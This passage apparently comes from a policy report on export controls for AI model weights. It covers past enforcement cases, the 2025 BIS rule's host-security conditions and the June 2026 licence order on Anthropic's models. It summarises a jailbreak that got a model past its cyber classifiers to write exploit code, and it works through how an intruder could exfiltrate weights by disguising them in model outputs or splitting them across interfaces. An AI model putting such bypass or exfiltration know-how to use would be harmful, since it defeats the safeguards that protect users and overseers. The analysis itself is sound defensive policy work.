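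Of these transfers, the cloud services most closely resemble API access to an AI model. US sanctions on Iran forbid the supply of services as well as goods and technology, so the authorities didn't have to show that cloud users had received a copy of anything. BIS had long interpreted the EAR as not covering the use of software through the cloud. The cloud violations were also easier to stop. SAP deactivated thousands of Iranian users' accounts, but closing an account does not remove software already installed on a customer's own computers.

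### Military data for foreign students

J. Reece Roth, a professor of electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee, worked on an Air Force project to steer small drones with plasma actuators, devices that use electrically charged gas to change the flow of air over a wing. Because the work was military, ITAR forbade giving the data to foreigners without a licence. In May 2005 Roth assigned a Chinese doctoral student, Xin Dai, to the project. The original plan was for an American student to handle the controlled data at Atmospheric Glow Technologies, the company that held the contract, while Dai worked separately at the university. But from about July the American student, on the company's instructions and with Roth's consent, emailed his weekly reports to Dai. An Iranian student, Sirous Nourgostar, had access to a device for testing the actuators. These were deemed exports, and they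 took place entirely in Knoxville.

Roth exposed them himself by asking for a licence. He wanted Nourgostar to take over from Dai, but the company objected, and on 5 May 2006 he took the matter to Robin Witherspoon, the university's export control officer. Witherspoon learned only then that Dai had been on the project for a year, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Government’s Trial Brief*. Witherspoon told Roth that the work was controlled and warned him not to disclose any of it on an upcoming trip to China.

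Roth took a weekly report to China on paper, more reports on a thumb drive and a controlled research proposal on his laptop. While there, he had Dai send him a paper containing project data through a Chinese professor's email account. When he landed in Detroit on 26 May, customs officers searched him and found the printed report and a copy of Witherspoon's email about the restrictions. Officials seized his laptop in Knoxville that night. Witherspoon had consulted the State Department two weeks earlier, which may be why officers searched Roth.

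A jury convicted Roth in September 2008 of conspiracy, wire fraud and fifteen illegal exports. The judge sentenced him to four years in prison, according to the Department of Justice's *Retired University Professor Sentenced to Four Years in Prison*.

On appeal, Roth argued that prosecutors had to prove he knew the data were on the government's list of military items. Martin (2011), writing for the Sixth Circuit in *United States v. Roth*, rejected this and held that Roth only had to know that his conduct was unlawful. There was plenty of evidence that he knew, including his own project plan, which said the work was subject to export controls, and a subcontract he had signed that mentioned them. The ruling concerns the law on military exports, but the Justice Department takes the same view of wilfulness in all export cases. If courts agree, an engineer who emails controlled weights abroad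 after a warning from the compliance office will find it hard to plead ignorance, though an engineer whom nobody had warned would be much harder to convict.

### How the exporters' records exposed the transfers

| Case | Transfers began | Exporter confirmed them | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | 2015 | 2020 | Guilty plea in 2025; just over $140 million |
| SAP | 2010 | 2017 | Settlement in 2021; over $8 million |
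| Roth | 2005 | 2006 | Conviction in 2008; four years in prison |

Cadence and SAP had useful records because they needed them for business. Cadence kept customers' email addresses to support its products, and SAP's servers recorded where each request came from. Roth's project produced weekly reports because the company paying for the work wanted them. An AI developer has similar reasons to log its customers' use of an API, but it may have no commercial reason to record every internal copy of its weights. The Chinese university's staff also registered with institutional email addresses, which someone secretly copying weights is unlikely to do.

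The border search was useful because Roth was carrying paper and a computer. It would have found nothing if he had put the files on a server and travelled without copies, and it could not have detected the transfers to his students, which crossed no border. The search mainly added proof that he had taken the data to China after the university warned him.

SAP's whistleblowers were right years before the company acted, but they had complained to the organisation profiting from the sales. SAP's audits found that a safeguard was missing, but the company could treat that as a future risk instead of looking for violations that had already happened. Cadence's review went further because staff compared the customer's name with outside records and with the email addresses in their own files. For model weights, the equivalent would be to check where copies had gone as well as whether the company had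 a rule about copying.

An accurate compliance review is useful only if managers act on it. Cadence's compliance staff correctly identified the military university, but within months the company was supplying a closely linked firm. Salespeople also had reasons not to ask questions. Commissions from sales to CSCC may have made up almost half of one account manager's pay in 2020.

Companies that voluntarily disclose violations give the government cases it might never find, and the government rewards them for it. The Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products* explains that, under the department's policy, a company that reports itself can normally expect to avoid prosecution and pay no more than it gained. SAP received those terms and Cadence did not, but the difference in their penalties doesn't measure the value of disclosure, because Cadence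 had supplied a military university and kept doing business with a related company after discovering the problem.

How well such penalties deter a company depends on how likely it thinks it is to be caught. Cadence paid roughly $140 million over exports worth $45 million. If every dollar of those sales had been profit, a company that cared only about money would have gained on average if its chance of getting caught was below 45/140, or about a third. Real profits are smaller than sales, and a conviction hurts a company in other ways, so a lower chance would be enough to deter most companies. The penalty may not deter a salesperson in a foreign office who earns a commission on the sale, since the company pays the fine.

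Brockmann of SIPRI adds that compliance depends on companies knowing what they hold and controlling who can access it, and that some companies and researchers may not realise they are exporters. Those exporters will not report themselves or keep the right records. This is less of a problem with frontier models, since few companies have them and they all have lawyers. It would matter more if a control also covered smaller models or university research.

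### What BIS can check

BIS's enforcement unit has $122 million, 299 positions and 25 officials posted abroad for the 2026 fiscal year. Kessler (2026), who runs BIS, told Congress in *FY27 BIS Budget* that the unit was "spread too thin" and had more cases and leads than its staff could handle. Kessler asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for 2027. Agency heads asking for money have reason to stress a shortage, but the unit is small for one that polices exports worldwide. According to the GAO, Congress's audit office, BIS as a whole grew from 403 funded positions in 2013 to 585 in 2024.

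Much of the work abroad consists of end-use checks, in which an official visits a foreign buyer. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 of these in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 took place before BIS granted a licence, to check whether the buyer was genuine. The other 1,786 were post-shipment verifications, to check whether goods were where they should be.

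For a post-shipment verification, specialists in the United States study shipping records, licences and intelligence to choose a risky export. An export control officer then visits the buyer to check whether the item is there and being used as authorised. The specialists rate the result favourable, unfavourable or unverified. A result might be unverified because the officer could not find the buyer or the buyer refused entry. After a bad result, BIS can put the buyer on a watch list or open an investigation.

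The Department of Commerce Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that BIS had selected 642 exports to China and Hong Kong for such checks between 2020 and 2024, out of more than 9.3 million, or about one in 14,600. This ratio makes coverage look worse than it is, because the total includes ordinary goods that don't need checking. But officers never carried out 23 of the checks that BIS itself had judged worthwhile, and another 76 stayed open past BIS's deadlines, half of them for more than a year. In 13 cases, BIS had not added buyers with bad results to its watch list. BIS managers learned of the backlog from the auditors because the tracking system could not send alerts about overdue checks.

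More officers and better software would help less with files than with machines, because a check relies on a machine being in only one place. An officer who finds the right serial number on the factory floor knows that the machine has not gone to a missile laboratory, but an officer who finds a weights file on the licensed server learns very little, since a perfect copy may be running in another city. Specialists would also have trouble choosing what to check, because a download leaves no shipping record at a port.

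The Cadence case involved both hardware and software. Technicians delivered hardware to addresses other than those on CSCC's orders, and they knew from the security rules that they were working on a military site. Anyone who visited the address on the paperwork might also have become suspicious. A licence key sent by email has no delivery address to visit. If CSCC had bought only software, Cadence's staff would have had fewer clues.

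Officials could adapt the checks to weights. Before granting a licence, they could examine whether the buyer was genuine and its data centre secure, which works as well for a file as for a machine. After the transfer, they could inspect access logs and records of outgoing traffic, but the company under inspection could alter these unless someone else held a copy. The 2025 US rule on weights put audit duties on the companies that would host them. Auditors can visit far more often than BIS's 25 officials abroad, though they still depend on the quality of the logs.

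Quick detection would also matter more for model weights. Old chip-design tools may remain useful for years, but a frontier model loses value quickly as newer ones appear. If an illegal export of weights went undiscovered for five years, as Cadence's exports of chip-design software did, the recipient would have had the model for most or all of its useful life.

### Violations nobody has found

All three cases are known because somebody detected them, so the court papers show how detection can happen but not how often it does. Three known cases would imply about six illegal transfers of software and data in total if the authorities learn of half of them, and about 300 if they learn of 1%.

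BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in the 2025 fiscal year, and the annual report describes 63 of them (a court sealed the other two). By its descriptions, 28 concerned guns, ammunition or their parts, and many of the rest concerned aircraft parts and electronics. Only four descriptions mention software, technology or data, and one of those cases was mainly about equipment. These convictions don't show whether illegal data exports are rare, or common but harder for agents to find than shipments of guns.

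Total fines are no better as a measure. BIS's administrative penalties rose from $10 million in 2024 to $108 million in 2025, but Cadence alone accounted for $95 million of the 2025 total, for sales that had started a decade earlier. The increase therefore doesn't show that BIS was catching a larger share of violations.

The Cadence papers hint at cases that might be missing. When Cadence suspended its sales in 2020, the head of CSCC complained to a senior Cadence executive and listed other American companies that were still doing business with CSCC. CSCC may have been exaggerating to win back a supplier, and the other companies may not have known that it was an alias of the university. BIS did not list it as one until June 2022, so before then a company that checked only the official list would have found nothing wrong.

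Detected cases also differ from undetected ones. Cadence and SAP were large companies with compliance departments, and Roth told the university's export control officer what he was doing. An exporter with no records or compliance staff would be less likely to appear in a settlement. Known thefts from AI companies, such as Linwei Ding's, also overrepresent cases that are easier to detect.

End-use checks can't correct for this, because BIS directs them at shipments it already suspects. To estimate how many violations it misses, BIS would also have to inspect some exporters at random. For frontier models it might not need a sample, because inspectors could examine the logs of every company that holds such a model. The logs would show fairly well what employees and licensed hosts had done with the model's weights, but an intruder skilled enough to copy the weights might also be able to erase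 the log entry.

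## The 2025 US rule: licences, audits and security conditions for weights

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS put model weights on its control list for the first time. In the earlier export cases, the authorities had depended on whatever records the exporter kept. The new rule would have made companies that stored an advanced model's weights abroad log its use, limit how fast data could leave the servers and pay for a yearly outside assessment. In May 2025, before any company had to comply, the next administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It repealed the rule in November 2026.

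### Which models the rule covered

The new entry, ECCN 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of any model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. For a language model, a standard estimate of the total is:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of weights and D is the number of tokens in the training data. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion weights, on about 15 trillion tokens. That comes to roughly 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, about a third of the threshold. A developer with 25,000 chips that each sustained 400 trillion operations a second would reach the threshold in about 116 days.

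The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose training computation as its measure because it tends to rise with a model's abilities and developers set a budget for it before training begins. A developer would therefore know in advance whether the control would apply, and an inspector could check the developer's figure against the number of chips used and how long they ran. But computation becomes a less reliable measure of ability as training methods improve. BIS noted that closed-weight developers had learned to get more advanced abilities from the same computation, and it promised to consider better measures.

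The entry excluded published weights. BIS knew of no open-weight model above the threshold and judged that, for now, the benefits of open models outweighed their risks, citing small research groups that study AI safety and small companies that build translation tools. People could also train a published model further without the control applying, as long as they added no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of a reference amount of training, whichever was higher.

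BIS also tied the threshold to progress in open models. If anyone published a model that would take more than 10²⁶ operations to match, the threshold would rise to that number. BIS reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a closed model weaker than one they could download. This kept the control focused on models that foreigners could not already get, whereas the encryption rules of the 1990s also restricted products already available abroad.

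It also gave foreign developers some influence over what the United States controlled. A Chinese company that distilled American models and published the result could have raised the American threshold. BIS planned to compare models by "an aggregate of widely used benchmarks", which can hide large differences in a single skill. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models at hacking in July 2026. If it had scored well enough on other tests, its publication could have lifted controls on American models that were much better at hacking.

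### Who would have needed a licence

The rule required a licence to send covered weights to any country, but exempted the transfers that BIS considered safest. The exemption, called License Exception Artificial Intelligence Authorization, let companies with headquarters in the United States or 18 other listed places, including Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, receive weights in any of these places. They could also hold weights elsewhere, except in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, which include China.

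| Recipient of an American developer's weights | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| A British company in London | No licence needed, under the exception |
| An American cloud company's data centre in Singapore | No licence needed if the data centre met the host-security conditions |
| A Singaporean company in Singapore | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |
| Any company in China | Licence needed, with a presumption of denial |

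The law firm Morrison Foerster's client note *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* described a presumption of denial for weights in general. One passage of the rule supports that reading, but its more detailed provisions started from a presumption of approval for the listed countries.

It is also unclear whether the host-security conditions applied within the listed countries, such as Germany. In its introduction to the rule, BIS required them for any use of the exception, but the provision on where approved data-centre companies could store weights imposed them only on facilities outside the listed countries.

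The rule let customers abroad keep using models through an API, because BIS wanted to control where the weights were stored, not who used them. It also let foreign engineers at companies based in the United States or the listed countries work with the weights without deemed-export licences. This second exemption spared the AI laboratories a great deal of paperwork, but it also meant that the rule did not apply to an employee like Linwei Ding until a file went abroad.

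The rule did apply to some models that foreigners made outside the United States. BIS treated the chips in a foreign data centre as a kind of factory, so if the chips were subject to US export rules, any covered weights produced on them were too. Fine-tuning the model later on other chips did not exempt it. A French company that trained a model above the threshold on such chips would have needed American permission to send the weights to a Brazilian company. BIS could not easily have detected a transfer between two foreign companies, and its power over the French company would have come mainly from that company's need for more chips.

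The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also warned cloud providers that customers based outside the listed countries might rent chips to train a covered model, then send the weights to a parent company abroad. The *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* told the provider to ask whether the customer intended to export the model, and to apply for a licence or tell the customer to do so. A provider that ignored the warning risked a charge of aiding and abetting if the weights then went abroad illegally. This was a practical way to detect exports, because a customer can hardly hide a training run of several months from its provider.

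### Why BIS thought it could control weights

BIS agreed with critics that weights are easy to copy, but concluded that officials should therefore examine each application closely, since they would get only one chance to stop a bad transfer. Whether this follows depends on how many people already hold the weights. BIS judged that there were few holders to regulate because developers closely guarded the weights of their most advanced closed models.

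BIS also expected its controls on weights and chips to support each other, since anyone who could not get the weights would need advanced chips to train their own, and the rule restricted those chips too. It made both licence requirements worldwide because Chinese companies had reportedly used subsidiaries in uncontrolled countries to buy chips. They could have used the same subsidiaries to receive weights.

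The argument about holders has held up fairly well, as no closed frontier model's weights are known to have leaked publicly since. The argument about chips looks weaker, because Moonshot trained a 2.8-trillion-parameter model. A country of concern can therefore produce large models despite American chip restrictions, though Moonshot's was less capable than the best American ones.

BIS had another reason to regulate storage abroad rather than ban it. American developers might need foreign data centres to serve foreign customers well, and foreign companies might find uses for the models that American ones would miss. A ban would have kept the number of copies low but prevented that business. BIS meant its conditions on the data centres to allow the business while making theft harder.

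### Security conditions for companies that host weights

A data-centre company could apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to become a validated end user (VEU) and so receive large numbers of advanced chips without a licence for each shipment. *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* lists what the company had to do in return. Three paragraphs of that list, on general security, AI-specific security and staff, also applied to hosts that held weights under the licence exception. These hosts had until 15 January 2026 to comply.

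The conditions served most of the tasks that make up enforcement:

| Condition | Enforcement task |
|---|---|
| Storage devices that hold no other organisation's data | Preventing the transfer |
| Highest federal security category and FedRAMP High controls | Preventing it |
| Yearly attestation by an outside assessor | Preventing it, by finding weak security early |
| Background checks and an insider-threat programme | Preventing and detecting it |
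| Limits on how fast data can leave, with monitoring | Preventing and detecting it |
| Logs of how people use the model | Detecting it and identifying who did it |
| Five years of records | Identifying and punishing those responsible |
| BIS audits, with loss of VEU status for failures | Detecting and punishing violations |

The requirement for dedicated devices addressed the common cloud computing practice of having several customers share one machine. An attacker who rents space on a shared machine may find a flaw that lets them read another customer's data. Dedicated devices remove that opportunity and mean that fewer people have a legitimate reason to access the hardware.

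BIS took most of the general security requirements from standards that the US government already used for its own data. Hosts had to rate weights "high" for confidentiality, integrity and availability, the category for information whose loss could do severe or catastrophic harm. They also had to meet the roughly 400 controls of FedRAMP High, the strictest level at which federal agencies approve cloud services. BIS added nine more, including attempted break-ins to test the building's defences and a permanent security operations centre. Data centres could not have windows in the server area, and needed either a round-the-clock guard patrol or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

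The attempted break-ins would have tested whether these safeguards worked, but they would not necessarily have caught Ding, who had no need to break in. The staff conditions were aimed at people like him. The host had to screen everyone with unescorted access to the data centre and exclude anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of China or another embargoed country. People who had worked for companies based there needed extra checks on their continuing ties. But background checks cover a person's past, so they could have missed the Chinese start-up that Ding founded while already working at Google. The insider-threat programme, which the host had to keep running after hiring, had a better chance of detecting such activity.

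BIS also required hosts to keep logs of how people used the models, including through other companies' APIs and fine-tuning tools. SAP and Cadence had kept such records for business reasons, but a host would have had to keep them even if they had no commercial value. VEUs had to report their own failures to BIS, hand over records on request and cooperate with BIS audits of their facilities.

A VEU that broke these conditions could lose its status in one country or worldwide, and with it the right to import large numbers of advanced chips. For companies approved country by country, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set an allowance per country equal to about 40,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. For a cloud company planning a data centre on that scale, losing this right would have been far worse than the administrative fine for a violation. BIS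 could therefore use its control over chip shipments to enforce the security of weights, which it could not see.

The duties to report failures and to cooperate with audits came with VEU status, while the licence exception for weights required companies to meet only the three paragraphs on security and staff. A company that already had enough chips could therefore have held weights under the exception without becoming a VEU. It would still have had to follow the ordinary five-year record-keeping rules for exporters, and BIS could still have investigated it under its general powers.

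None of the conditions would have helped recover a stolen copy. BIS relied on its chip controls to limit the damage, because they might keep a thief from running the model on a large scale.

### The six-month limit on data leaving the servers

The condition most specific to weights limited how fast data could leave. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, a host had to work out the data rate the interface needed for its legitimate purpose, then monitor the interface and cap it at that rate. If the permitted rate was high enough for someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface could offer access only through "a narrow, well-defined API", such as one for asking the model questions or fine-tuning it. The host also had to secure that API against attempts to extract the model.

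The rate at which this stricter requirement began depends on the size of the file:

r = S / t

S is the size of the weights in bytes, and t is six months, or about 15.8 million seconds. For a 2.8-terabyte file, r is about 177 kilobytes a second. A 10-gigabit-per-second link is about 7,000 times faster and could move the same file in 37 minutes.

A text service can easily send that much. If a model writes 50 tokens a second to each customer and each token is about four bytes, the service sends each customer about 200 bytes a second. The table applies this rate to three file sizes.

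| Size of the weights | Rate that would extract them in six months | Simultaneous answers that send this much text |
|---|---|---|
| 130 GB (the largest original LLaMA) | 8 kilobytes a second | 41 |
| 1.56 TB (Kimi K3 as published) | 99 kilobytes a second | 494 |
| 2.8 TB | 177 kilobytes a second | 887 |

Any popular chatbot has more than 900 people waiting for answers at once, so almost every commercial service would have exceeded the threshold. Such a service could have kept running at the same speed as long as the host made sure that the interface did nothing except accept questions and return answers.

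The condition would have had more effect on the connections that a company's own engineers use. A remote login that can copy files at 10 megabytes a second would move 2.8 terabytes in a little over three days. The rule would have barred the host from leaving such a general-purpose connection open to the machines that held the weights, even for repairs. A monitoring screen that needs only 10 kilobytes a second could have stayed, because copying the 2.8 terabytes at that rate would take almost nine years.

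An intruder who had taken over the servers could still try to send weights out through the answers. A service with 100,000 answers in progress sends about 20 megabytes a second. If weights replaced all the text, the whole file would get out in 39 hours, but customers would notice the gibberish at once. If the intruder disguised the weights as 1% of the normal output, few people might notice, but the transfer would take about 162 days. The host would have that long to find the leak, and by then the developer might have released a better model. In the same rule, BIS assumed that a new generation of models arrives about every 12 months.

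BIS weakened the condition by applying the six-month test to each interface separately. Ten interfaces that each sent 170 kilobytes a second would all have escaped the stricter requirement, but together they could have leaked a 2.8-terabyte file in 19 days. The separate duty to cap each interface at its legitimate rate would have helped only if the host had defined "legitimate" strictly.

BIS also did not explain whether hosts should use the working size of the weights or the much smaller size a thief could compress them to. If a thief could make the file ten times smaller, the threshold for a 2.8-terabyte model would fall from 177 to about 18 kilobytes a second, and many minor interfaces would exceed it.

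If the cap on network traffic is a setting on the same server that holds the weights, an intruder who controls that server can remove it. A separate device at the edge of the network would be much harder to defeat, but the rule did not specifically require one. The guards and the vetting mattered too, because a cap on network traffic doesn't stop someone from carrying out a disk.

These flaws look fixable. BIS could have set one limit for the whole site, specified a compressed file size and required separate hardware. The calculation supports the basic idea, because a service can send text to hundreds of thousands of customers without giving anyone a connection that can copy files.

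### Objections to the conditions

Companies complained most about the burden. Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* described the rule's approach to chips as broad licence requirements with exceptions that depended on "complex and onerous" compliance. BIS's own estimate did little to address this complaint, because it covered the forms and left out guards, separate storage devices, outside assessors and engineers' time. BIS expected the whole rule, including the parts on chips, to produce about 800 extra submissions. Even at 1.5 hours each, BIS's figure for paperwork on licence exceptions, they would take 1,200 hours, less than a year's work for one employee.

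The cost of the controls on weights would have fallen on a small number of rich companies. The largest American cloud providers already run services that the government has approved at the FedRAMP High level, although they would have had to do separate work for each foreign data centre. The rule did not restrict API access, so a developer could also have avoided the conditions by keeping its weights in the United States and serving foreign customers that way, perhaps with slightly slower responses. The burden was a more serious objection to the limits on chips, which affected many more countries and buyers.

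A shortage of qualified assessors could have caused delays. BIS accepted only firms that the FedRAMP programme had accredited and that had already taken a cloud provider through certification at the High level. This excluded inexperienced firms, but hosts around the world, all facing the same deadline, would have competed for a limited group of American-accredited assessors.

The annual assessments also left out the protections designed specifically for weights. Assessors had to attest that the host met the general federal security standards, but not that it limited output rates, used dedicated devices or vetted staff, which other paragraphs of the rule required. BIS would therefore have had to take the host's word on these protections unless it inspected the host itself, which its small staff abroad could seldom have done.

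The rest of the rule also relied on self-reporting. A developer would have counted the operations used to train its model, and could have decided whether an open model already matched it. VEUs were supposed to report their own failures to BIS, which SAP had done only years after its auditors first warned it.

This objection is weaker for weights than for ordinary exports. BIS would have had perhaps a dozen companies to watch instead of thousands, and could have checked the training compute a developer reported against the number of chips it was known to have. A company that filed false reports would also have risked prosecution and losing its chip supply. But the supplement did not require anyone to keep a copy of a host's logs outside the host's control.

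The most serious gap was the one export law leaves around the developer's original copy in the United States. The rule did not make permission to export depend on the security of a developer's American sites. A copy in Singapore might have had guards, rate limits and yearly inspections while the original in Texas had whatever security its owner chose, and a foreign intelligence service would have attacked the easier of the two.

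Each foreign copy of the weights adds another building, another staff and often another government that might seize the equipment. The rule addressed these added risks, and BIS never promised that it would make theft impossible. The conditions would probably have stopped most criminals and made an insider's work much harder, but they were unlikely to stop the kind of state operation that RAND puts at the top of its scale.

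### From non-enforcement to repeal

Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department announced in a press release that it planned to rescind and replace the rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Akin Gump, another law firm, reported in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had told the agency's enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The deadline for the host-security conditions was still eight months away.

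No host therefore had to pass an assessment or cap an interface because of the rule, and BIS never punished anyone under it. The rule's fate shows how vulnerable such a control is to politics, but not whether the conditions would have kept weights safe. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes protests from industry and from American partners and allies before the announcement. The encryption controls of the 1990s also gave way partly under commercial pressure, but only after the software had spread around the world, whereas the government abandoned the control on weights before it began.

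The press release did not repeal the regulation, and the text remained in the federal regulations for the next 18 months. A copy checked on 26 August 2026 still contained the whole of Supplement No. 10, including the six-month limit and the January 2026 deadline. Anyone who read only the regulations would have thought that hosts that had not complied had been breaking the law for months. Pillsbury wrote that companies had to judge the risk for themselves. A future administration might have taken a different view of a rule that had not been repealed.

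In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, whether the press release the government used to drop the rule was itself a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. The Act requires an agency to send a new rule to Congress before it can take effect.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) ended the uncertainty with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which formally rescinded the earlier rule and noted that the rule "has never been enforced". The rescission took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster lists ECCN 4E091 and several licence exceptions among the provisions removed. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and the worldwide reach of its rule on foreign-made chips.

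As of early December 2026, the US control list has no entry for model weights. The output-rate and storage conditions applied only to weights "specified in ECCN 4E091", so they no longer apply to any weights. A developer can generally copy an unpublished frontier model to a data centre in a friendly country without a licence and without meeting any federal security standard for exports. Broader restrictions still apply to unpublished weights, including embargoes, bans on certain recipients and military uses, and BIS's power to require a licence by letter. BIS is accepting comments on the new interim rule until 19 January 2027, but the rule contains no proposed replacement for the control on weights.

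It mainly addresses remote access to chips. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that chips now need a licence if the exporter knows they will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold equals about 760 H100 chips. This may hinder a Chinese developer training a frontier model on rented machines abroad. It would do much less to stop someone who already has a copy of the weights from running the model, since one user ran Kimi K3 on 16 chips, about 2% of the threshold.

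## The first controls on AI models in use: the US order of June 2026 and China's draft of October 2026

No company ever had to comply with the 2025 rule on model weights. The first US export control that an AI developer had to obey came by letter in June 2026 and lasted 18 days. It covered people who used two hosted models as well as anyone who might receive a copy. In October, China proposed a control on copies of its most advanced models that would still let foreigners use them online.

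### Eighteen days in June

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted organisations that defend computer systems. Both run on the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer safeguards. Fable has classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and block requests that could help a cyberattack. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

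Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a way past Fable's safeguards. Their prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Accounts differ about what happened next. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic had refused. He described the bypass as enabling the "operability of a cyber weapon" (quoted in Rozenshtein, 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*). Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique.

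At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. From then on, it needed a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). The requirement covered deemed exports, so it applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic did not comply. He cited the risk that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models.

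Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that later represented one of Anthropic's customers. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it would disable both models for everyone, and both were off by midnight. The company called the order a misunderstanding and objected that one narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people.

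Two days later, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, asked Lutnick for his evidence. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they also asked whether other public models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability.

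Lutnick partly relaxed the order on 26 June. A second letter let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a licence to a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* reports that Lutnick also kept the right to change the list at any time.

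On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing a new BIS evaluation of the diversion risk, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had promised to look for security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on standards for future releases. Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises. Fable 5 became available again to users worldwide on 1 July.

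Anthropic's later tests cast doubt on how dangerous the bypass had been. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that all eight other models tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, which no American agency could switch off. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and the tests covered only the reported technique, whereas officials may have worried about what a better one would make possible. But government researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also tested the safeguards and, according to Anthropic, judged even the original version extraordinarily strong. That makes the scale of the first response harder to explain.

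### Two legal grounds and a lawsuit

Lutnick's letter relied on two powers. The first, in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, lets the Commerce Department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before. The second, in section 744.22 of the EAR, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Just Security notes that the department had already sent is-informed letters like Lutnick's fairly regularly to stop exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China.

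Section 744.22 concerns particular countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including Canadians and Britons. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but finds no precedent for a requirement this broad. BIS could have defended the breadth as it defended the worldwide requirements of the 2025 rule, by pointing to Chinese companies' use of foreign subsidiaries. Chinese companies had also allegedly reached Claude through resellers, so a ban limited to China would have missed them.

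The power over emerging technologies raises a procedural problem. The four House members asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public notice process that, in their reading, the 2018 Act requires before officials identify an emerging technology. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and did not need to, because is-informed letters don't require the sign-off that licence decisions do (S&P Global, 2026). That may be a good answer for section 744.22, but it doesn't settle what the Act requires for an emerging technology.

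Legion LegalTech, an American customer of Anthropic with employees in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. It sued the government in Washington on 23 June and, according to The Next Web (2026), asked the judge to vacate the order. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the central claim in *Legion LegalTech v. United States* was that the government lacked authority under the 2018 Act and other laws. Legion also argued that Fable and its answers were "informational materials", which Congress has placed outside the president's emergency powers over trade.

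Legion dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so the court never ruled on these arguments. Anthropic had more at stake than any customer, but it obeyed the order and then negotiated. Its compliance shows that the threat of penalties worked, but is little evidence that the order was lawful. The next developer to receive such a letter may challenge it.

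### Whether using a model is an export

The government's hardest legal problem was identifying what Anthropic had exported. The weights of a hosted American model normally stay in the United States. Reddie (2026) observes in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that only access to the model's abilities crosses the border. For example, a customer in Paris sends a question and gets text back.

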